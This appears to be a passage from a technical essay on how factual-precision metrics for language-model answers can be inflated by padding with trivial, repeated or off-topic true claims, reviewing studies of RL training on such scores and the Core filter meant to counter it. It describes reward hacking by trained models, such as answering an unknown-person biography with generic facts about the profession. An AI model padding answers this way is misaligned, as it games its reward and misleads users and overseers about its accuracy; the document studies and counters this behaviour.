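Both models in these tests are small and date from 2023 or earlier. Current models make fewer errors in ordinary answers, so padding can raise their scores less. GPT-4o's biographies had a precision between 90% and 95% in the length experiments described earlier, and adding Mistral's trivial sentences, with a q of 0.83, would lower it. But a stronger model can probably also write padding that passes more often, as the perfect score for the Rami text suggests. The formula still applies to new models, but P and q need measuring again.

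The results may depend on which model judges the claims. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the ordinary answers, split them into claims and checked the claims. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with those from GPT-3.5, but that comparison used FActScore's original biographies, which weren't padded. A stricter judge might reject "Adil Rami can move" because Wikipedia doesn't mention it, and a more lenient one might accept every such claim.

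The padding was also deliberate, so the tests show that a metric rewards padding when it occurs, but not how often models pad by themselves or whether training on the score makes them do so, which the next section takes up. One small check suggests that ordinary answers contain some repetition. A single annotator read 40 normal answers from Mistral and gave them an average of 2.83 for repetitiveness, on a scale where 3 means that a few facts recur in different forms. The average for triviality was lower, at 1.60. The sample was not random, since Jiang and colleagues chose half the answers because their filter had removed many claims and half because it had removed few. Nobody rated the padded texts, but they are clearly worse.

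Newer tests of factuality metrics have mostly examined problems other than inflation. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) makes controlled changes to texts and finds that weaknesses known from short documents persist in long ones and are often worse. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) also builds test sets by inserting errors, and it describes several predecessors. One of these, GO FIGURE (2021), checked whether ten metrics were sensitive to the amount of error and found that ROUGE, which measures word overlap, sometimes gave higher scores to more corrupted summaries.

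Such tests check whether a score falls when errors increase, but a metric can pass them and still reward padding. FActScore fell from 54.0% to 47.7% when Jiang and colleagues corrupted the biographies, and the inflation appeared only when they added sentences.

### Empty phrases and faulty verifiers

Padding can inflate a score even if the verifier makes no mistakes, but another kind of inflation depends on the verifier's mistakes. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied this second kind in metrics that compare a summary with its source document. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring fifth of summaries under each metric, which led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a full sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. They then scored the fragment and the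 sentence, each on its own and added to the end of real summaries.

Four of the six metrics scored the phrases alone more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. One of the four relies on an entailment classifier, and the other three are models trained to rate summaries. Appending a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. The score barely changed when GPT-4o-mini was prompted to rate the summary. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that such inputs look nothing like ordinary summaries, but reply that developers present these metrics as working for any document and summary.

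A better verifier would stop giving "the document discusses" a high score, which is an error, but it would still accept "Renn was a person", because that claim is true. Improving the verifier can even make padding raise the score more, because q rises if the verifier stops rejecting obvious truths.

The two faults can also combine. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck, one of the trained models, gave a claim that water has "structural memory" a score of 0.005 and the fragment alone 0.98. Together they scored 0.49, the average of the two. An example for UniEval, another trained model, shows the same pattern, with 0.48 and 0.99 combining to 0.74. In both examples, the verifier gives an empty phrase an undeserved high score, and the combined score looks like an average of that score and the claim's own. The other two printed examples scored above the average, so averaging doesn't explain all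 the results.

Another experiment by Ramprasad and Wallace tests something closer to off-topic padding. They had a language model add an irrelevant sentence from the source document to summaries with known errors. A verifier should accept such a sentence, because the source supports it. But under most of the metrics, adding it raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did.

The GPT-4o-mini judge again held up well, but it rates a whole summary at once, so there is no count of claims to inflate. In a decompose-then-verify pipeline, it would check each claim separately and lose that advantage. Its ratings also depend partly on facts learned in training. When a document contradicted well-known facts, the judge scored the true but unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, whereas its error rate was 0.2% when the document was accurate. Such a judge may accept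 the claim that Renn breathed even if the encyclopedia entry never mentions it.

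## What happens when the score is used as a training reward

The padded texts in Jiang and colleagues' tests came from models deliberately trained to pad. Training on a factuality score could also teach a model to pad, even if nobody intends it, because training makes whatever raises the score more frequent. Researchers have used such scores since 2023 to make models more accurate, and some report reward hacking, where a model raises its reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose.

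### From score to reward

The older approach prepares the training data in advance. Researchers sample several answers to each prompt, score them, and pair higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) built such pairs automatically, and *FLAME* (2024) compared all 45 pairs among ten biographies of each person, discarding ties. If both versions of the Renn answer were among the ten, the padded one would score higher, 0.80 to 0.60, and the model would learn to write more like it.

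Reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model writes them during training. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the rest less probable. The adjustment applies to whole answers, so a padding sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more probable along with the rest of it. According to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), the same happens to sentences copied from a source. The model's next answers may then contain more padding for training to reinforce. This cycle can't occur when training uses a fixed set of pairs, because the model's new answers are never added to the data.

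### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. The team, from Meta and the University of Washington, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about what it knows before answering. During training, they counted claims with a faster version of VeriScore that took less than five seconds per answer on 32 GPUs.

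Their reward for an answer is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims (S in the earlier formulas), and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards detail, with each further claim adding less than the one before. For the third, the untrained model writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the two answers is better. It is instructed not to check facts and to ignore length. Chen and colleagues call this the relevance term, but it is a single judgment of overall quality and doesn't count off-topic claims.

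Each of the last two terms is meant to block a shortcut. Rewarding precision alone can favour very short answers. Adding a reward for detail prevents this, but a model could then score very well on both by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Something similar happened in an early experiment, when Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

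This answer scores so well because its ten correct claims about immigration law bring the first term of the formula to 10/11, or 0.91. If the model had only admitted that it knew nothing about Wildes, the answer would have contained no claims and the first term would have been 0.

### The reward for the padded Renn answer

The same calculation for Edda Renn gives these values for the first term:

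| Version of the answer | Supported claims | F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 10 | 0.55 |
| Three padding claims added | 9 of 13 | 0.64 |
| Four padding claims added | 10 of 14 | 0.67 |
| Ten padding claims added | 16 of 20 | 0.76 |
| Four unsupported claims deleted | 6 of 6 | 0.86 |
| Only "Renn was a marine biologist" | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |

Ten padding claims raise the first term from 6/11 to 16/21, a gain of 0.22. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1, so the relevance term can lower the reward by at most 0.1, and only if the original answer beat the reference and the padded one lost to it. Even then, the padded answer scores 0.12 higher. The detail term adds about 0.01 to this gap when λ is 0.01, and 0.09 when λ is 0.1. In this example, μ would have to exceed 0.22 for losing to the reference to outweigh the gain from padding.

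The relevance term can be enough to deter smaller amounts of padding. Three padding claims add just under 0.1 and four add 0.12, so losing a comparison outweighs the gain from up to three. But this works only if three harmless sentences change the judge's verdict, and they may not.

The term works better on longer and more accurate answers. If 29 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, roughly the average for the model Chen and colleagues finally chose, it takes 22 padding claims to gain more than 0.1. A judge is much more likely to notice that many. The term therefore protects least against padding in short answers with many errors, such as biographies of obscure people.

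Deleting the four errors raises the first term more than adding ten padding claims does. It would take 24 padding claims to match the gain from deletion, so padding is useful mainly when the model can't identify which of its claims are wrong.

### What each term did in training

Chen and colleagues trained separate models with different parts of the reward and tested them on six sets of prompts. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means equal quality.

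| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
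| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o judged the answers to be worse. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking and say that some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

The number of supported claims also rose, although the same paper warns that training on precision tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers. The increase is larger than the table shows, because reinforcement learning started from a version of the model fine-tuned on its own most accurate answers, and that version averaged only 17.5 supported claims. The added 1 in the denominator may have helped by lowering the reward for one-claim answers, but it has little effect at 40 claims. Padding is another possible explanation. Under the padding formula, adding safe claims at a precision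 of around 50% raises the score even without a reward for detail. Some of the new claims may also be useful facts that the model learned to recall.

Adding the detail term raised both precision and the claim count, which Chen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they looked more closely, they found that the model had included more general statements that were correct but less pertinent. The table's averages fit this finding. Compared with the model trained on precision alone, this one produced 8.3 more supported claims and 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net addition was supported. Genuine detail is rarely supported that often. GPT-4o's precision fell as its biographies got longer, and Chen and colleagues' own model lost precision when they added the same detail term to a reward that included relevance. In that case the net addition was 3.8 supported and 2.0 unsupported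 claims, so about 66% of it was supported, a slightly lower share than in the rest of the answer. These percentages are rough because they come from differences between separately trained models.

The detail term had a surprisingly large effect. With λ at 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.05. Chance variation between training runs may explain part of the difference between the two models.

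The model trained on precision alone has a win rate of 43.5%, while the model trained on precision and relevance has a win rate of 54.4%. Their precision differs by less than two points and their claim counts by about one, so someone who saw only the factuality figures would consider them equivalent.

However, the win rate also depends on things other than padding. The relevance term rewards winning almost the same kind of comparison, so the second model may have partly learned a style that such judges favor. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by using a small Llama model as the judge in training and GPT-4o in the evaluation. Judges can also favor vivid false details, so a model may lose comparisons because it has stopped inventing them. This can't explain the gap between these two models, which make about the same number of unsupported claims, but it may explain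 part of the drop below 50%.

With λ at 0.1, the model gave 88% more supported claims than the untrained one, and its win rate fell below 50% again. Chen and colleagues chose the version without the detail term as their main model.

They also trained a model with DPO, using only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. More accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without this rule the model might simply have learned to write less. Precision rose to 67.8%, almost as high as with reinforcement learning, but the win rate was only 37.8%, so matching lengths did not protect quality. Matching lengths also can't prevent padding, because a model can replace a risky claim with a trivial one of the same length.

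Even the main model's answers contain some repetition. Chen and colleagues present its answer to a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York as an example of improvement. The untrained model had listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist at the hospital, and the trained model's answer contains no such invention, which is the most important improvement. But it gives both the hospital's address and its founding in 1736 twice, and it mentions that the institution has "undergone significant transformations". A judge of overall quality may not penalize such repetition.

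Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked their results and that the model may have adapted to the quirks of VeriScore, which they used as both the training reward and the evaluation metric. Part of the 23-point gain in precision could come from padding that the relevance term didn't catch.

### A second team with the same problem

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, reports similar behaviour in two Qwen3 models trained with VeriScore as a reward. The 8-billion-parameter model's share of incorrect claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%. But its score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers to everyday requests, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. The 4-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score fell much less, from 41.7 to 38.4. These scores are corrected for answer length, so shorter answers alone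 are unlikely to explain the larger drop.

Chen, Asai and colleagues describe how a model can exploit the reward by adding correct but irrelevant information or by writing trivially true, high-level statements instead of informative details. They illustrate the latter with an answer from the VeriScore-trained model that is more superficial than one from a model trained on their own reward.

They also tried giving credit for every claim the sources did not contradict, even unsupported ones, so that the model would not be penalized when the search found nothing useful. The model then produced correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. The padding formula also applies to this reward, because sources are even less likely to contradict an empty claim than to fail to support it.

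Their own solution replaces the average with a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Adding a true but useless claim doesn't change this result, so padding can't raise the reward. After training on this reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but almost as many correct ones (8.6 compared with 8.8). Its AlpacaEval score was 53.9, close to the original 54.7.

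An all-or-nothing reward favours answers with fewer claims, because each additional claim is another chance to fail. Chen, Asai and colleagues limited this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

### An attempt to reproduce the gains

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reported the first independent reproduction of five training methods. Three of them are FLAME, FactAlign and the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, use rewards designed for short questions with a known answer. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the trained models with the original on two sets of short questions and two sets of long-form prompts.

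None of the methods brought a general improvement. With Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, precision was 34.2% on biographies (35.1% for the untrained model) and 62.4% on the fact-seeking instructions of Alpaca-Fact (61.8% for the untrained model). FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, but its one-sentence answers contained only 0.4 supported claims on average. The only other significant gain was in F1@20 on biographies, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward raised from 0.325 to 0.342 when off-topic claims were not counted.

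Amatya and colleagues argue that the rewards are part of the problem. They examined biographies from the model trained on Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward and found that those with more off-topic claims received higher rewards, as expected from the formula.

They also print answers like the one about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The first term of the reward was 0.93, which requires at least 13 supported claims. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple, and the first term was 0.84. These answers come from a first training run that left out the relevance term, but including it would have changed their rewards little. A competing answer that stayed on the subject, got 2 of 10 claims right and won the judge's comparison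 would still have a total reward of only 0.28.

Off-topic claims were common. For each method that answered at length, 178 to 223 of 490 biographies contained at least one. Amatya and colleagues then had a language model label the irrelevant claims and stopped counting them as supported, which caused the drops in precision mentioned earlier.

Two of the researchers checked the labels by judging 300 claims without seeing how the language model had labeled them. Where the two agreed, they confirmed the model's label for 99% of the claims it had kept as relevant but only 55% of those it had removed as irrelevant. They were instructed to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, so the 55% may be too high. Much of what the filter removed did address the question, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are an upper bound.

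### Whether training caused the off-topic claims

These counts would show that a model learned to hack its reward only if training increased them. The untrained model went through the same filter, so its counts can be compared with the trained model's.

| Model | Off-topic claims per biography | Drop in precision (points) | Off-topic claims per Alpaca-Fact answer | Drop in precision (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
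| Untrained | 1.4 of 12.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 of 19.9 | 12.7 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward | 1.1 of 10.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 of 17.6 | 15.3 |
| FLAME | 0.9 of 10.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 of 18.2 | 12.1 |
| FactAlign | 1.3 of 11.7 | 5.9 | 3.7 of 18.1 | 11.4 |
| KnowRL | 1.3 of 11.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 of 20.8 | 11.1 |

On biographies, the untrained model had the most off-topic claims. Amatya and colleagues report that 36% of the biographies from the model trained on Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward contained such claims, which matches the low end of the range for all methods (178 of 490). On Alpaca-Fact, that model did slightly worse than the untrained one, with 25% of its supported claims off-topic compared with 20%. This might be a sign of reward hacking, but a difference of 0.4 claims in one of two tests is weak evidence. If the filter makes errors at a similar rate for both models, they probably affect the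 comparison less than the absolute numbers.

The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues was unlikely to detect learned reward hacking, because the model learned so little during reinforcement learning. They ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and used LoRA instead of training the whole model. The average reward stayed between 0.69 and 0.74 in each of five blocks of 80 steps, whereas a model learning to exploit its reward would have shown a clear rise. Most of the change in the model's answers had already happened in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fell from 41.6% to 23.6% in the supervised stage and was 23.1% after reinforcement learning.

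The study shows that the reward can be hacked, but training barely changed the model, so we can't conclude that training taught it to hack the reward. For the same reason, the study can't refute the gains that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report. Amatya and colleagues say that their results reflect training with a tenth of the budget, not the method itself. They also found no measurable benefit from the relevance term, but that term works by steering training, so it couldn't have done much in this run.

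Another rerun suggests that the effect can be larger under other conditions. *Only Say What You Know* used a VeriScore reward as a baseline, and the average F1@K of Llama-3.1-8B over five benchmarks rose from 61.5 to 68.0. Qwen3-14B rose from 67.5 to 69.2, but the two smaller Qwen3 models lost about half a point each. These scores also come from VeriScore, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement was padding.

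The evidence that training causes padding therefore comes from the two Chen teams, whose runs changed their models far more. Both teams inferred the padding from lower ratings by language-model judges and from reading examples. The strongest evidence is the ablation comparing results with and without the relevance term. Counting off-topic claims before and after a full-length run would be more direct.

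There is less evidence that training teaches models to repeat themselves. In one biography from the FactAlign model, VeriScore gave credit twice for the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader. But when Amatya and colleagues retrained a small Gemma model with FactAlign's method, which labels answers as good or bad by their F1@100, the share of answers that contained the same sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. The answers also became shorter, going from 705 words to 593, while claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0.

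## Core: counting only informative, unrepeated claims

Jiang and colleagues also proposed Core, a filter between the splitting and verifying steps, to counter the inflation they measured. Core takes the claims from any splitter, drops those that are trivial or repeat another claim, and passes the rest to the verifier. The score is still factual precision, S/T, but S and T count only the claims that Core kept.

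Unlike ordinary pipelines, Core compares every claim with every other, so it can detect a repetition twenty sentences later. It selects claims without checking them against the evidence source, so the selection isn't based on whether they are true.

### The selection rule

Core treats the choice of claims as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each claim i has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it drops it, and a weight wᵢ for how much the claim is worth keeping. Core then solves:

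maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every pair in which one claim entails the other

and Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0

The first constraint allows at most one claim from any pair in which either claim entails the other. This covers paraphrases, which entail each other, and pairs in which a general claim follows from a more specific one.

The second constraint deals with splitters that invent claims, like the one that produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Someone chooses a minimum share p, between 0 and 1, of the kept claims that must follow from the sentences they came from. The coefficient pᵢ is p − 1 if the sentence entails the claim and p if it doesn't. Suppose Core keeps n claims, and a of them follow from their sentences. The sum is then

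a(p − 1) + (n − a)p = np − a

and requiring this to be at most 0 means that a/n must be at least p. With p at 0.8, for example, each faithful claim contributes −0.2 and each invented one +0.8, so Core needs four faithful claims for every invented one. Setting p to 1 excludes all invented claims, and setting it to 0 removes the constraint. "Renn won the Lindqvist Medal" passes this test even though it is unsupported, because the answer does say so.

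A claim can conflict with several others, so Core doesn't use the simpler method of deleting duplicates one at a time. If a compound claim entails three smaller ones, Core keeps either the compound claim or the three parts, depending on the weights.

### Weighting claims by how surprising they are

If every weight is 1, Core keeps as many claims as the constraints allow, however empty they are. To favour informative claims, Jiang and colleagues use the weight

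w(c) = −log P(c | H)

where H is a set of stock statements that are likely to be true of anything the question could be about. For biographies they wrote nine: X is a person, breathes, exists, is a name, is unique, is famous, has some abilities and is a star, and somebody knows X. A claim that is certain given these statements has a weight of 0. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6.

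Counting how often such claims appear in ordinary text wouldn't give good probabilities, because people rarely write down the obvious. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on examples where the task is to estimate how probable one statement makes another. Entailment models work best on short texts, so Core compares the claim with one stock statement at a time and uses the lowest weight it finds:

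w(c) = min over h in H of −log P(c | h)

One stock statement that makes a claim nearly certain is therefore enough to make it nearly worthless.

Core then uses a second classifier to check whether any stock statement entails the claim, and if one does, caps this weight at 0. It also subtracts a small number, ε, from every weight. Otherwise, Core could keep a worthless claim without lowering the total. Subtracting ε makes that claim's weight negative, so dropping it increases the total.

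A claim that escapes the cap is removed as trivial only if its estimated probability is above e^−ε, which is about 0.95 when ε is 0.05. When ε is small, the method therefore depends heavily on the second classifier to filter out trivial claims.

The printed formula for the cap has the condition reversed. It sets the weight to 0 when no stock statement entails the claim and leaves the weight unchanged when one does. The text says Core should exclude entailed claims from verification, so anyone implementing the method should follow the text.

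Core may also keep a claim with a negative weight if p is between 0 and 1. Suppose p is 0.8 and an answer has three faithful, informative claims, one trivial claim with a weight of −ε, and one invented claim with a weight of 2. Core can't keep the invented claim with only three faithful ones. But the trivial claim counts as faithful because it follows from its sentence, so adding it allows Core to keep the invented claim too, for a net gain of 2 − ε. Setting p to 1 prevents this.

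Core uses the weights only to choose claims. Each chosen claim then counts equally in S/T, however informative it is.

### Detailed claims and listed alternatives

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the weights with a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. A splitter might produce the four claims in this table from it, and each claim entails the ones above it. The probabilities are hypothetical.

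| Claim | Probability given "Collins is a person" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collins was a pilot | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 | 0.002 | 6.2 |
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

Core can keep only one of the four. With uniform weights all four choices are equally good, so the solver might keep "Collins was a pilot" and drop everything else. The informativeness weight makes it keep the last claim, which contains all the information in the other three.

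The choice is less obvious when a compound claim competes with its parts. If a claim c₁ combines c₂ and c₃, Core prefers the compound when

P(c₁) < P(c₂) × P(c₃)

because taking negative logarithms turns the product into the sum of the two weights. (This leaves out ε, which Core subtracts once for the compound and twice for the parts, so the compound wins an exact tie.)

The claim that a man has excellent communication and interpersonal skills can be split into two parts, one for each skill. People with one of these skills often have the other, so the probability of the combined claim is higher than the product of the two parts' probabilities, and Core should keep the parts. Uniform weights would also lead Core to keep the parts, because there are two of them.

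Mutually exclusive alternatives have the opposite effect. "The coin lands heads" and "the coin lands tails" each have a probability of 0.5, so their product is 0.25, but the probability that both are true is close to 0. Core therefore keeps the compound claim, which is false, and the answer scores 0/1 instead of getting credit for the one claim that must be true.

This works only if the splitter includes the compound claim in its list. If it returns just "heads" and "tails", Core keeps both, because neither entails the other and no constraint rules out contradictions. The answer then scores 1/2, as it would without Core.

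### The padded Renn answer

The padded biography of Edda Renn has 20 claims, 16 of which are supported. Core selects claims in one step, but the table shows the effects of removing repeated claims and trivial claims separately. The figures in the table are for classifiers that make no mistakes.

| Claims counted | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| Without the four trivial claims | 12 of 16 | 0.75 |
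| With only one of the five statements of her profession | 8 of 12 | 0.67 |
| Without the two claims about Bergen | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |

Core removes the trivial claims because the stock statements entail them. For example, "Some people knew her" follows from "somebody knows X". The original statement that Renn was a marine biologist and its four paraphrases entail one another, so Core keeps only one of the five.

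That leaves 12 claims and a score of 0.67. "Bergen is in Norway" and "Bergen has a harbour" remain because they are specific and don't repeat anything. Core removes them only with its optional relevance weight. A language model judges whether the sentence each claim came from is relevant, and Core multiplies the claim's informativeness weight by 1 if it is and by 0 if it isn't. Then 10 claims remain, and the score returns to the 0.60 it had before the padding.

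With Core, the padded answer no longer gets the same score as the answer with two errors corrected, which still scores 0.80. An answer with a single safe claim still gets a perfect score, as it does with unfiltered precision.

The relevance check applies to whole sentences, so padding can pass if it shares a sentence with a relevant claim. If the answer had said that Renn was "born in Bergen, a Norwegian city with a harbour", the sentence would be relevant and the two facts about Bergen would pass.

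### Scores with Core

Jiang and colleagues applied Core to the ordinary and padded biographies from their first test. These are the scores with the filter in place:

| Metric with Core | Mistral, normal | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| FActScore with Russell-inspired splitting | 48.3% | 43.6% | 26.0% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
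| SAFE | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

With Core, the ordinary biographies score highest under all three metrics. GPT-2's trivial biographies, which had outscored Mistral's ordinary ones, now score close to zero. Jiang and colleagues also tested Core by inserting errors into biographies and then padding them. The padded versions never scored higher than the originals, however many sentences they added.

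The effect was even clearer on medical questions. Under SAFE with Core, Mistral's normal answers scored 71.3%, trivial text 4.2% and repetitive text 1.8%. Without Core, the trivial and repetitive text had both scored higher than the normal answers.

The margin is much smaller under the Russell-inspired splitter, where trivial biographies score 43.6% and normal ones 48.3%. Some of Mistral's supposedly trivial sentences may contain real facts, which Core should keep. Others may be empty statements that the classifiers failed to recognise.

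The low scores for repetitive text are harder to explain. If an answer only states one true fact twenty times, removing the repetitions leaves one true claim and a score of 1/1. Mistral's repetitive biographies had 78.0% precision before filtering, so removing exact repetitions alone should not have lowered the average to 21.9%.

This may partly be because the paraphrases weren't equivalent, as in the Kalki Koechlin sample. Core gives priority to the least probable version of a claim, so from twenty near-paraphrases it may well pick the one that differs most from the evidence. The filter may also have removed every claim from some answers, which then counted as zero. Both effects would penalise repetitive text, but for reasons other than the repetition itself.

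### What Core costs honest answers

Core also lowers the scores of ordinary answers. Biography scores dropped 4.4 points under FActScore but only 0.4 points under SAFE. Scores for answers to medical questions dropped 12.1 points under SAFE, from 83.4% to 71.3%.

We can use that drop to estimate how many claims Core removed. The unsupported share of the medical claims rose from 16.6% to 28.7%. Core can't add unsupported claims, so their share can rise only if the list gets shorter. If Core removed the same proportion of claims from every answer, at most 16.6/28.7, or 58%, remained, so it removed at least 42% of the claims in answers that nobody had padded. That minimum would be lower if some answers lost all their claims and counted as zero.

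A loss of this size may partly correct an inflated score. Ordinary answers contain some repetition and splitters add more, so correct information may have counted more than once. Core neither rewards nor penalises repetition, and it can raise a score if the answer repeats an error.

But the scores may also have dropped because, when several claims overlap, Core tends to keep the most specific one, which has the most parts that can be wrong. The average scores don't show how much of the 12-point drop came from each cause. Someone using Core on a new topic could find out by reading a sample of the removed claims and checking whether each was trivial or repeated.

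In either case, scores with and without Core are not comparable. A model that scores 71% with Core may be more accurate than one that scores 80% without it.

### One wrong date

Suppose an answer about Michael Collins gives the year of Apollo 11 as 1968 instead of 1969, and the splitter produces the same four claims as before. Three of them don't mention the year and are still supported, so the sentence scores 3/4 without Core. Core keeps only the most detailed claim, which is now false, so the sentence scores 0/1.

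There is a good case for this severity. The splitter produced the other three claims by removing details from a single statement, so counting them all gives the model three credits for one piece of knowledge. The answer's original statement was false. In a biography with 30 other claims, the error also makes only one claim out of 31 wrong, which seems proportionate.

However, a reader who learns that Collins flew on Apollo 11 has learned something true and important, even if the year is wrong. Core gives this sentence the same score as one that gets the mission, the role and the year all wrong. It also penalizes optional detail more heavily. If the model leaves the year out, the remaining three claims are all supported, and the sentence scores 1 with or without Core. If the model includes the year and is right with probability c, the expected score is (3 + c)/4 without Core and c with it.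 Including the year therefore lowers the expected score by (1 − c)/4 without Core and by 1 − c with it, four times as much.

If a model is 90% confident of the year, most readers would probably want it included. A model trained on precision would learn to omit the year under either score, but Core makes the incentive stronger. Although Core is designed to favour informative claims, it uses the weights only to select claims, so "Collins was a pilot" scores as high as the complete and correct sentence if the answer contains nothing more specific.

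The splitter could reduce the penalty by separating the sentence into "Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" and "Apollo 11 took place in 1969". Neither claim entails the other, so the sentence would score 1/2 if only the year were wrong. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that Core may work better with splitters that produce finer claims, though their reason is that the filter can only remove claims.

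### Padding that still passes

Core is least effective against easy facts that are distinct from one another. For example, an answer could add that Renn was a woman, spoke Norwegian, went to sea for her work and lived through the Second World War. None of these facts follows from "X is a person", and a classifier comparing pairs of claims would probably treat them as separate. If the encyclopedia entry supports ten such facts, adding them raises the Renn answer from 6/10 to 16/20, or 0.80, as the original padding did. The padding formula still applies, but m and q now refer only to the added claims that pass the filter.

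Whether these facts should count as padding is debatable. They carry information, and a reader who knows nothing about Renn might want some of them. But a model can guess many of them from her name, profession and place of birth, so getting them right is little evidence of how much it knows. Core measures how surprising a claim is given that Renn is a person, which can differ greatly from how surprising it is to someone who has read the first sentence.

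Core also keeps vague claims, for a similar reason. If the answer says that Renn "trained in Europe" rather than in Copenhagen, Core has no more specific claim to select, so the vague one gets full credit if it is supported.

Core also misses claims that follow only from several others combined. An answer that gives Renn's years of birth and death implies that she was alive in 1950, but neither year implies it alone. A model could add one such claim for every year of her life. "Alive in 1950" doesn't entail "alive in 1951", so even a perfect entailment classifier would find no forbidden pair among these claims.

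Someone also has to choose the stock statements for each kind of question. Jiang and colleagues suggest writing them by hand or asking a language model for a list. This is fairly easy for biographies, where every question is about a person. It may be harder for medical questions, which might concern drugs, symptoms or treatments, because a statement that is trivial for one topic may be informative for another.

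A list that is too broad can hide errors. "X is famous" is one of the nine statements for biographies, although it is false for most of the obscure people in the test set. If an answer calls an unknown marine biologist famous, Core drops the claim before verification, so the error doesn't lower the score.

The published tests also favoured the stock statements. The sample texts used to teach the models to pad contain claims that people exist, breathe, have abilities and are known to somebody, which are almost the same as the stock statements. The models learned to imitate these samples and had no chance to adapt to Core. A model trained on a Core-filtered score could learn which easy claims pass the filter.

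### Dependence on the classifiers

Every decision in the filter relies on a classifier. If the entailment model misses a paraphrase, the repetition stays in the score, and if it wrongly predicts entailment between two separate facts, Core drops one of them. Jiang and colleagues tried three entailment models and found that the resulting scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. The choice among these three therefore matters little for rankings, but all three could still make the same errors.

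An example in the Core paper shows how much one judgment can affect the score. A short text about the footballer Adil Rami yields nine claims, eight of them supported. Core reduces these to four, three of them supported, for a score of 75%. The supported claims are that Rami is a professional, a football player and a member of a football squad. The false claim is that he is a center-forward.

A stricter reader would say that being a center-forward entails being a football player and belonging to a squad. With those entailments, Core would keep only "professional football player" and "center-forward", and the score would be 1/2, although the text and the facts about Rami are unchanged.

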